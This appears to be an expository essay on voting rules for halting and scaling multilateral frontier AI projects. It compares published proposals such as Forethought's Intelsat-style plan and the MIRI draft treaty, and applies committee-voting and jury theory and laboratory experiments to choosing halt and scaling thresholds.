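# Stop-and-proceed rules for multilateral AI projects: who may halt, who must agree to scale, and how deadlock arises

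## What a stop-and-proceed rule is, and which AI proposals contain one

A stop-and-proceed rule is the part of an agreement between states that determines who may stop their shared work and who must agree before it expands. Such rules matter for artificial intelligence because several researchers have proposed a joint project, in which states would together own or govern the development of frontier AI (systems at or near the most capable of their day). One natural design lets any member stop the work and requires all or most members to agree before it expands.

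Suppose nine states share one large training run, the long computation that turns data into an AI model. Two-thirds of the way through, evaluators from one member state find that the unfinished model can break into a well-defended computer network without help, which nobody had expected. Their government wants to stop the run. Four other governments think the evaluators set the test up badly, and the remaining four are undecided. Given the same evidence and the same governments, what happens next depends on the project's rule for stopping. If any one member may stop the run, it ends that afternoon. If five members must vote to stop it, it continues while the governments argue. If the run needs fresh approval from all nine at the end of each month, it continues until that date and then stops, because the objecting government withholds its approval.

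### Terms and thresholds

A halt is an order that stops work already under way, such as a training run or a deployment (the release of a model to users). A scaling decision is a decision to go beyond what the members have already authorised: more computing power, a more capable model or a wider release. A restart is the resumption of halted work. Three numbers then describe most rules of this kind:

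- the halt threshold, *s*, is the number of members it takes to order a halt;
- the scaling threshold, *p*, is the number that must agree before the project scales;
- the restart threshold, *r*, is the number that must agree before halted work resumes.

In a project with nine members, the rule *s* = 1, *p* = 9, *r* = 5 means that any one member can stop the run, all nine must agree to scale it up, and five can restart it after a stop.

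Consensus exists when no member objects, while unanimity requires every member to vote yes. An absent or silent member therefore prevents a decision under unanimity but not under consensus. Drafters often use the two terms interchangeably. A veto is one member's power to prevent a decision that the others support. When *p* equals the full membership, every member has a veto over expansion. The power to halt alone is not a veto, because the member who uses it makes a decision rather than preventing one. If *s* equals the full membership, any one member can also veto a halt and so keep a dangerous run going.

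The default outcome is what happens if the members reach no decision. Every rule has one, even if nobody wrote it down. If the decision is about scaling, the project nearly always stays at its authorised size. If it is about work under way, the work may either continue or stop, and the relation between *s* and *p* depends on which.

### When refusing to continue is the same as stopping

"Any member can stop" and "all must agree to continue" sound like two descriptions of one power. They are, as long as the work needs constant reauthorisation. Take a project with *n* members in which work goes on only while *p* of them keep voting for it. A group of members can stop the work by withholding its votes once fewer than *p* others remain, which happens when the group has at least *n* − *p* + 1 members. So

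*s* = *n* − *p* + 1.

If a project has nine members and all nine must agree to proceed, any one of them can stop the work. If only six must agree, stopping it takes four. The number needed to proceed therefore determines the number needed to stop, so drafters choose only one of the two.

When approved work continues until someone stops it, the power to halt work is separate from the power to block expansion. A member that refuses consent to the next expansion does not stop the current run. *s* and *p* are therefore separate choices, and a rule can look more cautious than it is. With *p* = 9 and *s* = 5, every member must consent to an expansion, but four alarmed members cannot stop a run that they approved a month earlier.

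Most workable agreements would fall between these two, with permissions that lapse every month or quarter. Governments can then refuse permission only on the renewal date, so one that sees an alarming result on the second day of a thirty-day permission must wait twenty-eight days unless it also has a power to halt. If the members are too divided or distracted to vote, the project stops when a lapsing permission expires but continues under an open-ended one.

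All of this requires a clear line between continuing and expanding. If a run exceeds its computing budget by 10%, or engineers give a finished model another round of training, somebody must be able to say whether the original permission covered it. If the line is vague, it is unclear which threshold applies.

### Why stopping might be easier than expanding

The main argument for a low *s* and a high *p* is that a needless halt wastes time but can usually be remedied by restarting, while a catastrophe may leave nobody able to correct anything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop the second point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. They argue that humanity could probably survive most large AI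 harms but could not reverse the arrival of a superintelligence whose aims conflict with its own. They add that developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and conclude that limits should err on the side of stopping early.

People who don't share that estimate of the danger may still value a pause. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, says that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be enormously valuable while AI is speeding up its own development. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought would even accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for developers being better able to stop and start.

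A second argument is political, since no government wants its partners to override it on a matter that could decide its security. Forethought expects countries in a coalition to insist on checks and balances because each will fear that the others might disempower it. A veto over expansion is one such check, and for a small member it may be the main reason to join.

The strength of the first argument depends on who else is building, because a delay is reversible only if everyone else waits too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If a joint project halts while competitors continue, its members may lose the lead that allowed them to be careful, and they would not regain it by restarting. Forethought's answer is to give the project a temporary monopoly. Its members would ban frontier training runs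 outside the project, and countries that trained frontier models anyway would lose access to AI-related trade. The case for easy halts is therefore much stronger for a project with a monopoly or a long lead than for one competitor among several.

Critics of the asymmetry worry about deadlock, in which the members can agree neither to go on nor to change course. Forethought lists lower exposure to stalemate in the UN Security Council among the advantages of a coalition of democracies over a UN-led project. Critics also worry about slowness. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares rapid AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field and can't be run by issuing regulations. He doubts that international organisations, which are often slow, could run a competitive project.

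The third worry is that a member that can stop the work alone can demand concessions from the others for letting it continue. Forethought's account of how such a project might come about suggests that governments would readily see this leverage. It lists ways allies could press the United States to join, including threats to withhold chips and chip-making machines, to close their markets and to supply China instead. A right to halt would give members another such threat, and one that would take effect faster.

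### What the proposals contain

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most fully worked-out design for a joint project, though Forethought presents it as work in progress from a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue. The plan is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are allocated by ownership share, and the United States holds 52%. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States can supply alone. Major decisions include which goals and constraints developers build into the AI, its deployment, and the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

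Because members' votes carry different weights, no single *p* describes this rule, so it has to be described by which groups of members can carry a decision. The rule also depends on which decisions count as major. Forethought names neither starting a larger training run nor ordering one to stop. Its draft treaty covers larger runs indirectly, by requiring two-thirds of the voting share to agree on a "responsible scaling policy", but it does not mention halts. If halts count as ordinary business, the United States would be the only member able to halt the project by its own vote.

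Forethought proposes placing half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches (technical means of disabling them) that the leadership of every founding member could access. The switches are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it seized full control of the data centres once AGI existed. For the same reason, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Neither measure is an ordinary safety pause after a bad test result. Forethought does not specify whether one founder's leaders could use the switch without the others, so *s* could be 1 or much higher.

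The appendix to the same document, a treaty draft in plain English, is weaker. It requires only two-thirds of the voting share for a major decision, and it omits both the separate condition about founders and the kill switches. Anyone who used the appendix as a model text would lose two of the plan's main protections against its largest member.

Intelsat itself had a subtler rule, under which *p* in effect fell with time for some decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus a further 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia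 and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. The members took most decisions unanimously, which may be because the falling threshold encouraged compromise or because they seldom disagreed.

The MIRI draft is an agreement to stop most frontier development, not a joint project, but a project could borrow its decision rules. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sits above a technical body. The council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and without it the proposed change fails. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The parties may not train models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing before training starts, and either may refuse or demand changes.

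That approval comes once, at the beginning, and the draft's article on training gives neither country a right to stop the run on its own afterwards. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause, which lasts until it considers the run safe. But the veto over that body's decisions has no exception for pauses, so on a plain reading one council member could block a pause that the technical body wanted. Scher and colleagues think the advantage of the arrangement is speed, since the technical body can act first and face the veto afterwards. It can also tighten or loosen certain limits for thirty days on its own authority. In a treaty that already bans large runs, a blocked pause does limited damage. But if a project that exists to train frontier models copied the clause, each member would have a veto over stopping, which is nearly the opposite of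 what advocates of asymmetry want.

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence sets the halt threshold between one member and a majority. It would concentrate most frontier computing in a few sites under an international organisation. Member states would collectively hold remote off-switches, which a large enough minority could use even against the organisation's wishes. The example threshold is about 30%, or three of nine members, though the proposal leaves room for one above half. It is meant to let three members act when a larger group is shielding a dangerous project, without giving one member with a grievance the same power. The proposal is much less strict about expansion, and nothing like *p* = *n* applies to ordinary growth. A strong executive, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, would direct development, subject to checks by governments and a parliament's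 power to dismiss it.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the switch serves a different purpose. The United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until around 2040, and companies in several countries advance at comparable levels, so there is no single shared project. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists reversible progress as one of the plan's four principles: if the deal breaks down, each side can use kill switches it controls to destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal began. This penalizes the collapse of the agreement but does little for a member who wants to interrupt one training run while the agreement holds. The scenario has a looser mechanism for unsafe training practices, which the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it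 Actually a Deal?* quotes. A practice ends up banned everywhere when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout, generally regard it as unsafe, so a small state with an alarming result would have to persuade large ones.

### The case for giving members fewer powers

Some designers want to avoid giving many countries a veto. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project can secure most of its benefits if countries other than the United States have real influence over only a small number of decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which Forethought says would make it more likely to join and the project less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy. The claim about American participation is hard to dismiss, since a project without American chips or companies would govern very little, even with an ideal voting rule.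 The claim about bureaucracy depends on choosing the right few decisions, and leaving out halts is a considerable omission if the project is meant to be able to go slowly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an open global investment model instead of a joint project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. In his example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on their class, and any single country's holding might be capped at 20%. The host government, which is the United States in the main version, keeps its ordinary power to forbid a deployment or to stop work on more advanced models until they meet safety and security standards. Other governments can vote as shareholders, control what companies sell in their countries, use diplomacy, go to court in some circumstances, and as a last resort seize data centres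 on their own soil. Bostrom mentions only in passing that a set number of key-holders might be able to disable critical hardware remotely.

The model is attractive because most of it already exists. Company law and property rights are old and well tested, and wealthy and powerful people would have their own reasons to defend them. A new international body would need years of negotiation and would begin without a track record. Bostrom presents his model as imperfect but argues that it compares well with the realistic alternatives. However, it gives foreign governments little say over halts. If the nine states in the opening example had bought shares in such a company, eight of them would have to persuade the ninth, or a majority of the other shareholders, that the test result was serious.

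None of these designs has an ordinary decision rule that lets any member halt the project but requires all or most members to agree before it expands. Forethought's main plan comes closest, but only if a founder can use the kill switch alone and is willing to use it for something other than its stated purpose.

| Design | Who can stop work under way | Who must agree to expand | How much of the asymmetry |
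|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, main plan | The US by vote; founders' leaders by kill switch, against US defection | Two-thirds of votes and of founders, for deployment and release of weights | Both parts, incompletely |
| Forethought, draft treaty | The US by vote | Two-thirds of the voting share | Part of the limit on expansion |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes | Every council member | The limit on expansion only |
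| Multi-sovereign deterrence | About 30% of members | An executive, under checks by member states | The easy halt only, and not for one member alone |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The rival power, if the deal collapses | No joint decision on scaling | A last-resort stop only |
| Bostrom | The host government | The company, within the host's rules | None for foreign governments |

There is also no working joint project in which to observe such a rule. Bostrom noted in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AI effort, and that was still so in early December 2026. Governments have moved towards common oversight instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The November *Paris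 Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Dutch government (Government.nl, 2026), affirms that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is a reason to cooperate, but it falls short of shared ownership of a training run.

The nearest thing to an exception is EFAI, a European research initiative that joins public and private partners, which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries launched it as a planned non-profit laboratory, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, with initial funding of more than €1 billion, and is expected to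 begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Whether it becomes a joint project in the sense used here will depend on how much control the seven governments have over what it trains and whether any one of them can make it stop.

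## How many members should be able to stop work, and how many must agree to expand it

A halt rule can stop work that was safe enough to continue (a false halt) or fail to stop work that was too dangerous (a missed halt). Lowering the halt threshold *s* makes missed halts rarer but false halts more frequent. Similarly, a high scaling threshold *p* blocks dangerous expansions but also many safe ones. How good these tradeoffs are depends on how often members misjudge the evidence and, even more, on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

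### Nine members who judge independently

Suppose that each member reviews the evidence and reaches a view without knowing what the others think. If the work is safe, each wrongly calls for a halt with probability *a*. If it is dangerous, each overlooks the danger with probability *b*. The number of members calling for a halt then follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With *n* members, the probability of a false halt at one review of safe work is

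*F*(*s*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *a*ᵏ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from *s* to *n*,

and the probability of a missed halt at one review of dangerous work is

*M*(*s*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) (1 − *b*)ᵏ *b*ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from 0 to *s* − 1.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

Suppose *a* is 2% and *b* is 40%, so that members seldom object to a safe run but often miss a real danger. If any one of nine members can halt the work, a safe run continues only when none of them objects, which happens 0.98⁹ = 83.4% of the time. The other 16.6% of reviews of safe runs end in a false halt. A dangerous run continues only if all nine miss the danger, which happens about 0.03% of the time (0.4⁹).

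| Halt threshold *s* (of nine) | False halts, if the work is safe | Missed halts, if the work is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 9.9% |
| 5 | less than 0.0001% | 26.7% |

Requiring a second member to agree before work stops prevents more than 90% of false halts. With monthly reviews, the project would go from about two false halts a year to about one every six years. Missed halts become about fourteen times as likely but remain rare. If a majority must agree, the project almost never stops safe work, but it misses more than a quarter of real dangers.

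For expansion, suppose that each member approves a safe step 95% of the time. All nine then approve it only 63% of the time, while at least eight approve it 93% of the time. Suppose also that, as before, each member overlooks the danger in a bad expansion 40% of the time. All nine then wrongly approve it in 0.03% of cases, at least eight in 0.4%, and at least six in 9.9%. Requiring eight approvals instead of nine therefore lets through thirty more of every hundred safe expansions, but also three or four more of every thousand dangerous ones. These figures slightly understate the case for unanimity, because the project can resubmit a refused expansion. If members judge it afresh, a safe step has an 86% chance of passing within two attempts.

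### When one alarm should be enough

The choice between *s* = 1 and *s* = 2 matters only when exactly one member raises an alarm. If nobody does, the work continues under either rule, and if two or more do, it stops under either. In the example, exactly one member raises an alarm in 15.3% of reviews of safe work and 0.35% of reviews of dangerous work.

Let *q* be the probability, before the review, that the work is dangerous. Let *D* be the cost of a missed halt and *H* the cost of a false one. Allowing one member to stop the work avoids an average loss of *q* × 0.35% × *D* per review, and it adds an average loss of (1 − *q*) × 15.3% × *H*. In general terms, *s* = 1 beats *s* = 2 when

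*qD* / [(1 − *q*)*H*] > *a*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹ / [(1 − *b*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].

For these nine members the right-hand side is about 43. If one review in a hundred concerns dangerous work, a single member should be able to stop the project only if a missed halt is at least about 4,300 times as bad as a false one. If a false halt loses a week, a missed halt must be as bad as losing 82 years. Two members is the better threshold when the ratio is between about 58 and 4,300, and three is better once it falls below 58. Someone who thinks the worst likely outcome is an expensive but recoverable cyberattack might well choose two. Scher and colleagues, who think that humanity could not recover from a misaligned superintelligence, would choose one at almost any value of *q*.

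The number 43 is also the factor by which the odds of danger fall when one member raises an alarm and the other eight stay silent. An alarm multiplies the odds by 30, because members raise one in 60% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones. Each silence divides the odds by 2.45, so eight silences divide them by about 1,300. Together, they reduce an initial risk of 1% to about 1 in 4,300. A project with *s* = 1 stops anyway, because its members have decided that even this small remaining risk is too high.

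Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, reached the same inequality by studying firms. They asked how many members of a committee should have to approve an investment when each member sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. Requiring everybody's approval is best if bad projects are common or costly enough. If "approve the investment" is replaced with "let the run continue", their condition for unanimity becomes the condition above for *s* = 1.

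They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. Since the number needed to continue is *n* − *s* + 1, *s* should rise as members join. With the error rates used here, the figure that determines whether one member or two should be needed to stop work is 1.2 for a project of five, 43 for nine and more than 800,000 for twenty. If a treaty gives each of nine founders the power to halt work and then admits eleven more states on the same terms, the effect of the rule changes a great deal even though its wording stays the same.

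Sah and Stiglitz compare committees with two other structures. In a hierarchy, a proposal must pass every level, while in a polyarchy it goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. A project with *s* = 1 and *p* = *n* expands only if every member agrees, as in a hierarchy, and halts if any one member decides to, as in a polyarchy. A hierarchy differs from a unanimous committee in the order of evaluation. Evaluating a proposal level by level saves effort, because the first refusal ends the process, but it takes longest. Committee members evaluate at the same time, which is quicker but takes more effort. For a joint project, simultaneous evaluation also has the advantage that members form their answers without knowing each other's.

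In the model, every member has the same aims and equal skill, and members can tell each other only yes or no. None of these assumptions fits a joint AI project very well. The state that hosts the data centres would probably have much better access to the AI model than a small partner, and it might have different reasons for wanting the run to finish.

### When members rely on the same evidence

These calculations assume that members' errors are independent. Raising 0.4 to the ninth power makes sense only if the ninth member has a 40% chance of overlooking a danger that the other eight have overlooked. If all nine rely on one evaluation that is wrong in 20% of dangerous cases, then all nine are wrong in those cases, and no threshold, not even *s* = 1, brings missed halts below 20%.

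Shared error also makes the choice of threshold matter less. Suppose each member still overlooks 40% of dangers, but half of those misses come from the shared evaluation. In the remaining cases, each member errs independently a quarter of the time. The rate of missed halts is then 20.0% with *s* = 1 and 20.8% with *s* = 4. If members' false alarms are still independent, letting one member halt the work causes a false halt at 16.6% of reviews and adds almost no safety. If false alarms are shared too, members tend to raise them together, and the threshold hardly affects the rate of missed or false halts.

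This changes if one member has different evidence. Suppose eight members follow the shared evaluation, which misses 20% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe cases. The ninth runs its own tests, with the original error rates of 40% and 2%. With *s* = 1, the project misses a danger only when both sets of tests miss it, which happens in 8% of dangerous cases. With *s* = 2, the ninth member cannot halt work alone, so the project still misses 20% of dangers. An alarm from the ninth member alone is also serious evidence now, because the other eight all rely on one evaluation. It multiplies the odds of danger by about six, which raises a prior risk of 1% to nearly 6%. In this case, *s* = 1 is better than *s* = 2 if a missed halt does at least about 16 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold was 4,300 times when all nine judged independently.

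The best argument for letting one member halt a project applies when most members share a source of information and at least one does not. A drafter who wants that benefit has to supplement the voting rule by giving members enough access to the model, and enough computing power, to run tests that the project's staff did not design. Otherwise, all nine members rely on the same report, and their rights to halt protect against little more than a misreading of it.

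Members may also agree because someone has pressured them. *When Consensus Acquits* drops the usual assumption that judges are independent and considers courts that an outsider may have captured. An honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous, so under the best rule a bare dissent may carry more weight than a consensus. The paper gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Similarly, eight governments that depend on the ninth for chips might all produce reassuring reviews that deserve little weight.

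### Members with different interests, and the one that disagrees

The discussion so far has assumed that every member wants the same thing. The classic economic account of voting thresholds, by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock in 1962, allows for members who want different things. External costs, which a member bears when others decide against its will, fall as the required number of votes rises. Decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise with the threshold, and steeply near unanimity, where any member can hold out for a concession. The best threshold minimises the sum of these two costs. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) summarises the external-cost argument that a majority can push through a bad project by making the minority pay part of the bill, whereas unanimity allows only changes that make nobody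 worse off. It also cites Guttman's reply that unanimity rejects many projects that are worthwhile overall. If passing a bad project and rejecting a good one are equally serious mistakes, and gains and losses are symmetric, a simple majority does best.

For expansion, this reasoning supports a high *p*, because a member that loses the vote may have its own security put at risk. It gives much weaker support for a low *s*, because a member that halts the work alone imposes external costs on the other eight, who had no say. The reasoning also counts only costs to those who vote. Nine governments could unanimously approve a deployment that endangers everyone else, and a higher threshold protects states outside the project only by making approval rarer.

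People who choose thresholds may give minorities too little protection even when they have good reason to protect them. In the lab experiment *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, groups of five chose voting rules for 21 distributions of gains and losses, before learning how much each member would gain or lose from a change. They could choose rules under which a single vote was enough, but they tended to choose balanced rules, which under-protected minorities and led to substantial losses. Negotiators may also favour thresholds near the middle of the range, even when one kind of error would do much more harm than the other.

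A low *s* can cause trouble even when every member is public-spirited. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents who can each take some action alone and want to do so only if its true value, *V*, is positive. Each sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that somebody takes a harmful action is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as *N* grows, because the most optimistic agent decides for everybody. If *V* is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of acting, but the chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

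The curse also applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. Any one member can then block it, so the most pessimistic member decides. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so five members with a veto each would block a step worth +1 in 58% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council's veto as an example, though they allow that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest misjudgment. A project with *s* = 1 and *p* = *n* has both problems, because any member can halt work and any member can block an expansion. Both rules push the project towards doing less than its members would choose if they pooled what they knew.

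Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to correct the bias. Agents can share their data and reasoning before deciding. Each agent can also discount its own view by asking what *V* would have to be if no other agent saw things the same way. In an example where true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, an agent acting alone should act on any positive estimate, but one of four agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 1. Agents can also vote. With five agents and a true value of −1, a majority makes the wrong choice only about 3% of the time.

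These remedies are awkward for a halt rule, because a member that discounts its own alarm when nobody else shares it will overlook more real dangers. A project with *s* = 1 on paper will then behave as if *s* were higher. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a needless halt, and the basic model treats the two errors as equally harmful. The curse is milder for actions that others can undo, including a halt if the project can restart, although Bostrom and colleagues warn that members may then waste effort undoing each other's decisions.

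It is uncertain how well the theory holds outside the model. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored prevailing opinion. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, takes up that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that other forces, such as deference to authority, may have held lone actors back so strongly that the curse brought the amount of lone action closer to the right level. Similarly, if governments are reluctant to stop an expensive project that their allies want, a rule biased towards stopping may only offset that reluctance.

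### Waiting to learn, and learning by going ahead

A vote against expansion is often a vote to wait and see, so the value of waiting should affect *p*. Messner and Polborn model a group that can adopt an irreversible project now or decide again in a second period. In each period, every voter either gains from the project or does not, and all share its cost. At the first vote they know only whether they would gain now, but waiting lets them learn whether they would gain later before they decide.

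If voters cannot postpone a decision, a simple majority is the best rule in the symmetric version of this model. If they can, the best rule is a supermajority of between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds, whatever the number of voters. In a group of nine, six members would have to agree. A higher threshold makes voters more careful about bad projects, because they can postpone with less fear that a later majority will impose the project on them. It also makes them readier to adopt good projects at once, because the project may not get enough votes later. As a result, a project can pass immediately under a supermajority rule when it would have failed under a simple majority.

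They also show that having the option to wait can hurt a group, though it never hurts an individual. A voter that postpones a decision leaves it to a future majority that may not include that voter, so the group may be better off if it has to choose now or never. Drafters therefore should not assume that every extra opportunity to pause and reconsider is worth having.

Six of nine is some way short of unanimity, but a treaty should not simply adopt that number, because the model's assumptions may not hold for an AI project. The model assumes that the group loses nothing by waiting for information, that each voter's gains are independent of the others', and that nobody can lose more than a fixed amount. An AI project that waits may lose its lead, which is a reason for a lower *p*. But its members most need to know whether the system is dangerous to all of them, and a single mistake could cause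 very large losses. Both are reasons for a higher *p*.

Some information comes only from going ahead. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) studies a group that chooses repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, where members learn whether the risky option benefits them only while the group uses it. Such a group experiments too little, because members with a decisive vote know that they may lose their influence as other voters become supporters or opponents. Suppose nine states consider a wider release that will help the industries of some and damage those of others. A state that doesn't know which group it will be in may oppose the release, because five winners could afterwards outvote four losers. Strulovici shows that the group can experiment less than any one of its members would if that member made all future decisions alone.

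Requiring unanimity does not reliably fix this. A veto lets a losing member get out, but it also lets that member stop an experiment that the others have learned benefits them. Messner and Polborn note that in Strulovici's model, unanimity may produce more or less experimentation than a simple majority. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, by Bowen and Anesi, points to compensation as a remedy. In their model, a committee without veto players can reach the best amount of experimentation if it can redistribute even small sums. With veto players, the sums must be large enough. A joint project that gives every member a veto over expansion would therefore have a reason to share revenue, or access to the AI model, with members that stand to lose.

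The experimental evidence on Strulovici's idea is mixed. *Collective experimentation* tests a simplified version in the laboratory, comparing majority rule with the rule that is best in theory, which allows no voting during an experiment. Majority rule did better, which is mildly encouraging for a project whose members keep the right to stop a run halfway.

Strulovici's result alone is not a sufficient reason to lower *p*, because in the model the group can abandon the risky option at any time and only voters are affected. Releasing an AI model's weights may be irreversible. If it also puts outsiders at risk, a level of experimentation that is too low for the members could still be too high for everyone else.

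### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations for nine members assume that each votes as its own evidence suggests. Sah and Stiglitz defended this assumption, but they considered only members that vote with their evidence or against it. A member can also ignore its evidence, and *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that it may have good reason to do so under a unanimity rule.

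If expansion needs the votes of all nine members, a member that has seen a worrying test result may still vote yes. Its refusal makes a difference only if the other eight vote yes, and if they are voting on their own evidence, that means eight separate tests have come out well. If each test is right 70% of the time, eight good results and one bad one put the odds at about 377 to 1 that the expansion is safe, so the worried member votes yes. Other worried members reason the same way, and a yes vote no longer shows what a member's test found. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model, where all must agree to convict, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury. In a joint project, the equivalent of a wrongful conviction is a dangerous expansion that passes because every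 doubtful member relied on the others.

The result depends on jurors voting once and not talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either mistrials or limited communication among jurors, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is again each juror's best strategy. Under those conditions, unanimity outperforms every other rule. A joint project is closer to this version in one respect, because members can discuss an expansion and vote on it again.

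Plain unanimity does some of its damage because members cannot register a doubt without blocking the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proposes majority rule with a separate veto. Members can vote yes, vote no or use a veto, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. The paper proves that this rule is at least as good for every member as the commonly used unanimous rules, and better for some.

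In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), the same three economists, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn. They ran 48 sessions with 18 students each. In each of 50 rounds, the students formed two groups of nine. A computer secretly picked a red or a blue jar and showed each student one ball from it. In the first setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Each group then voted, without discussion, on which jar it was. Everybody earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Red stood for the status quo, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it.

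Over the last 25 rounds, groups were wrong 38.3% of the time under unanimity, 12.7% under majority rule with a veto and 12.3% under simple majority. Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to choose blue when blue was right. Under that rule, 47% of the students who saw a red ball blocked, about twice as many as the theory predicts. About 31% of students always blocked when they saw red, and 41% never did. The students who voted strategically could not make up for those who just voted for the colour they saw, because one refusal was enough to block blue. When students had a separate veto, only about 2% of those who saw a red ball used it. The rest voted no and left the decision to the majority.

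In the second setting, one warning was strong enough to outweigh all the other evidence. The blue jar held 99% blue balls, and the red jar held only 30% red ones. A red ball multiplied the odds of the red jar by 30, as much as an alarm in the nine-member example, but eight blue balls divided them by only 16. Groups made mistakes 29.3% of the time under simple majority, 10.0% under unanimity and 13.3% under majority with a veto. The difference between the last two could be chance. Giving each member the power to block helps when a danger is easy to overlook and false alarms are rare, but when warnings are weaker, it helps if members can object without blocking. Majority with a separate veto did well in both settings.

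Bouton and colleagues also tested majority with a veto using different button labels. The button marked "red" now cast the veto, and students who only wanted to vote no had to press "abstain". In the first setting, mistakes rose from 12.7% to 36.3%. Bouton and colleagues doubt that a change of labels would fool experienced diplomats, but guarding against the problem has no downside. A ballot on expansion should offer "no" as the ordinary way to object and keep the veto as a separate, deliberate act.

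For nine members, such a rule might require six yes votes and no veto. A government with a troubling but inconclusive result could vote no without vetoing, and the count would show how many others had one. The same approach would work for halts. One member could stop the run outright, or two or three could stop it by registering a concern that none of them would have acted on alone. It is uncertain how much a joint project would gain from this, because its members would talk before voting and the students did not. Bouton and colleagues accept that people with the same aims could pool their information by talking under either rule, and they cite earlier experiments in which discussion greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. In their theory, the separate veto still works better when members' aims differ too much for them to trust each other's reports, as would often be the case for governments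 sharing a frontier AI project.

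## What happens when members disagree: the Security Council compared

A veto leaves the default outcome in place, so it is only as safe as that default. In a joint project where every decision needs the agreement of all nine members, one member's refusal to scale up keeps the project at its present level of capability, a refusal to renew permission for a run ends it, and a refusal to halt a dangerous run lets it continue.

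People who distrust vetoes in AI governance usually have the UN Security Council in mind. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision that the other fourteen support. Critics say this stops the Council from acting while wars go on. How much of that criticism applies to a joint AI project depends on what continues during a deadlock.

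### The Council's rule and its record

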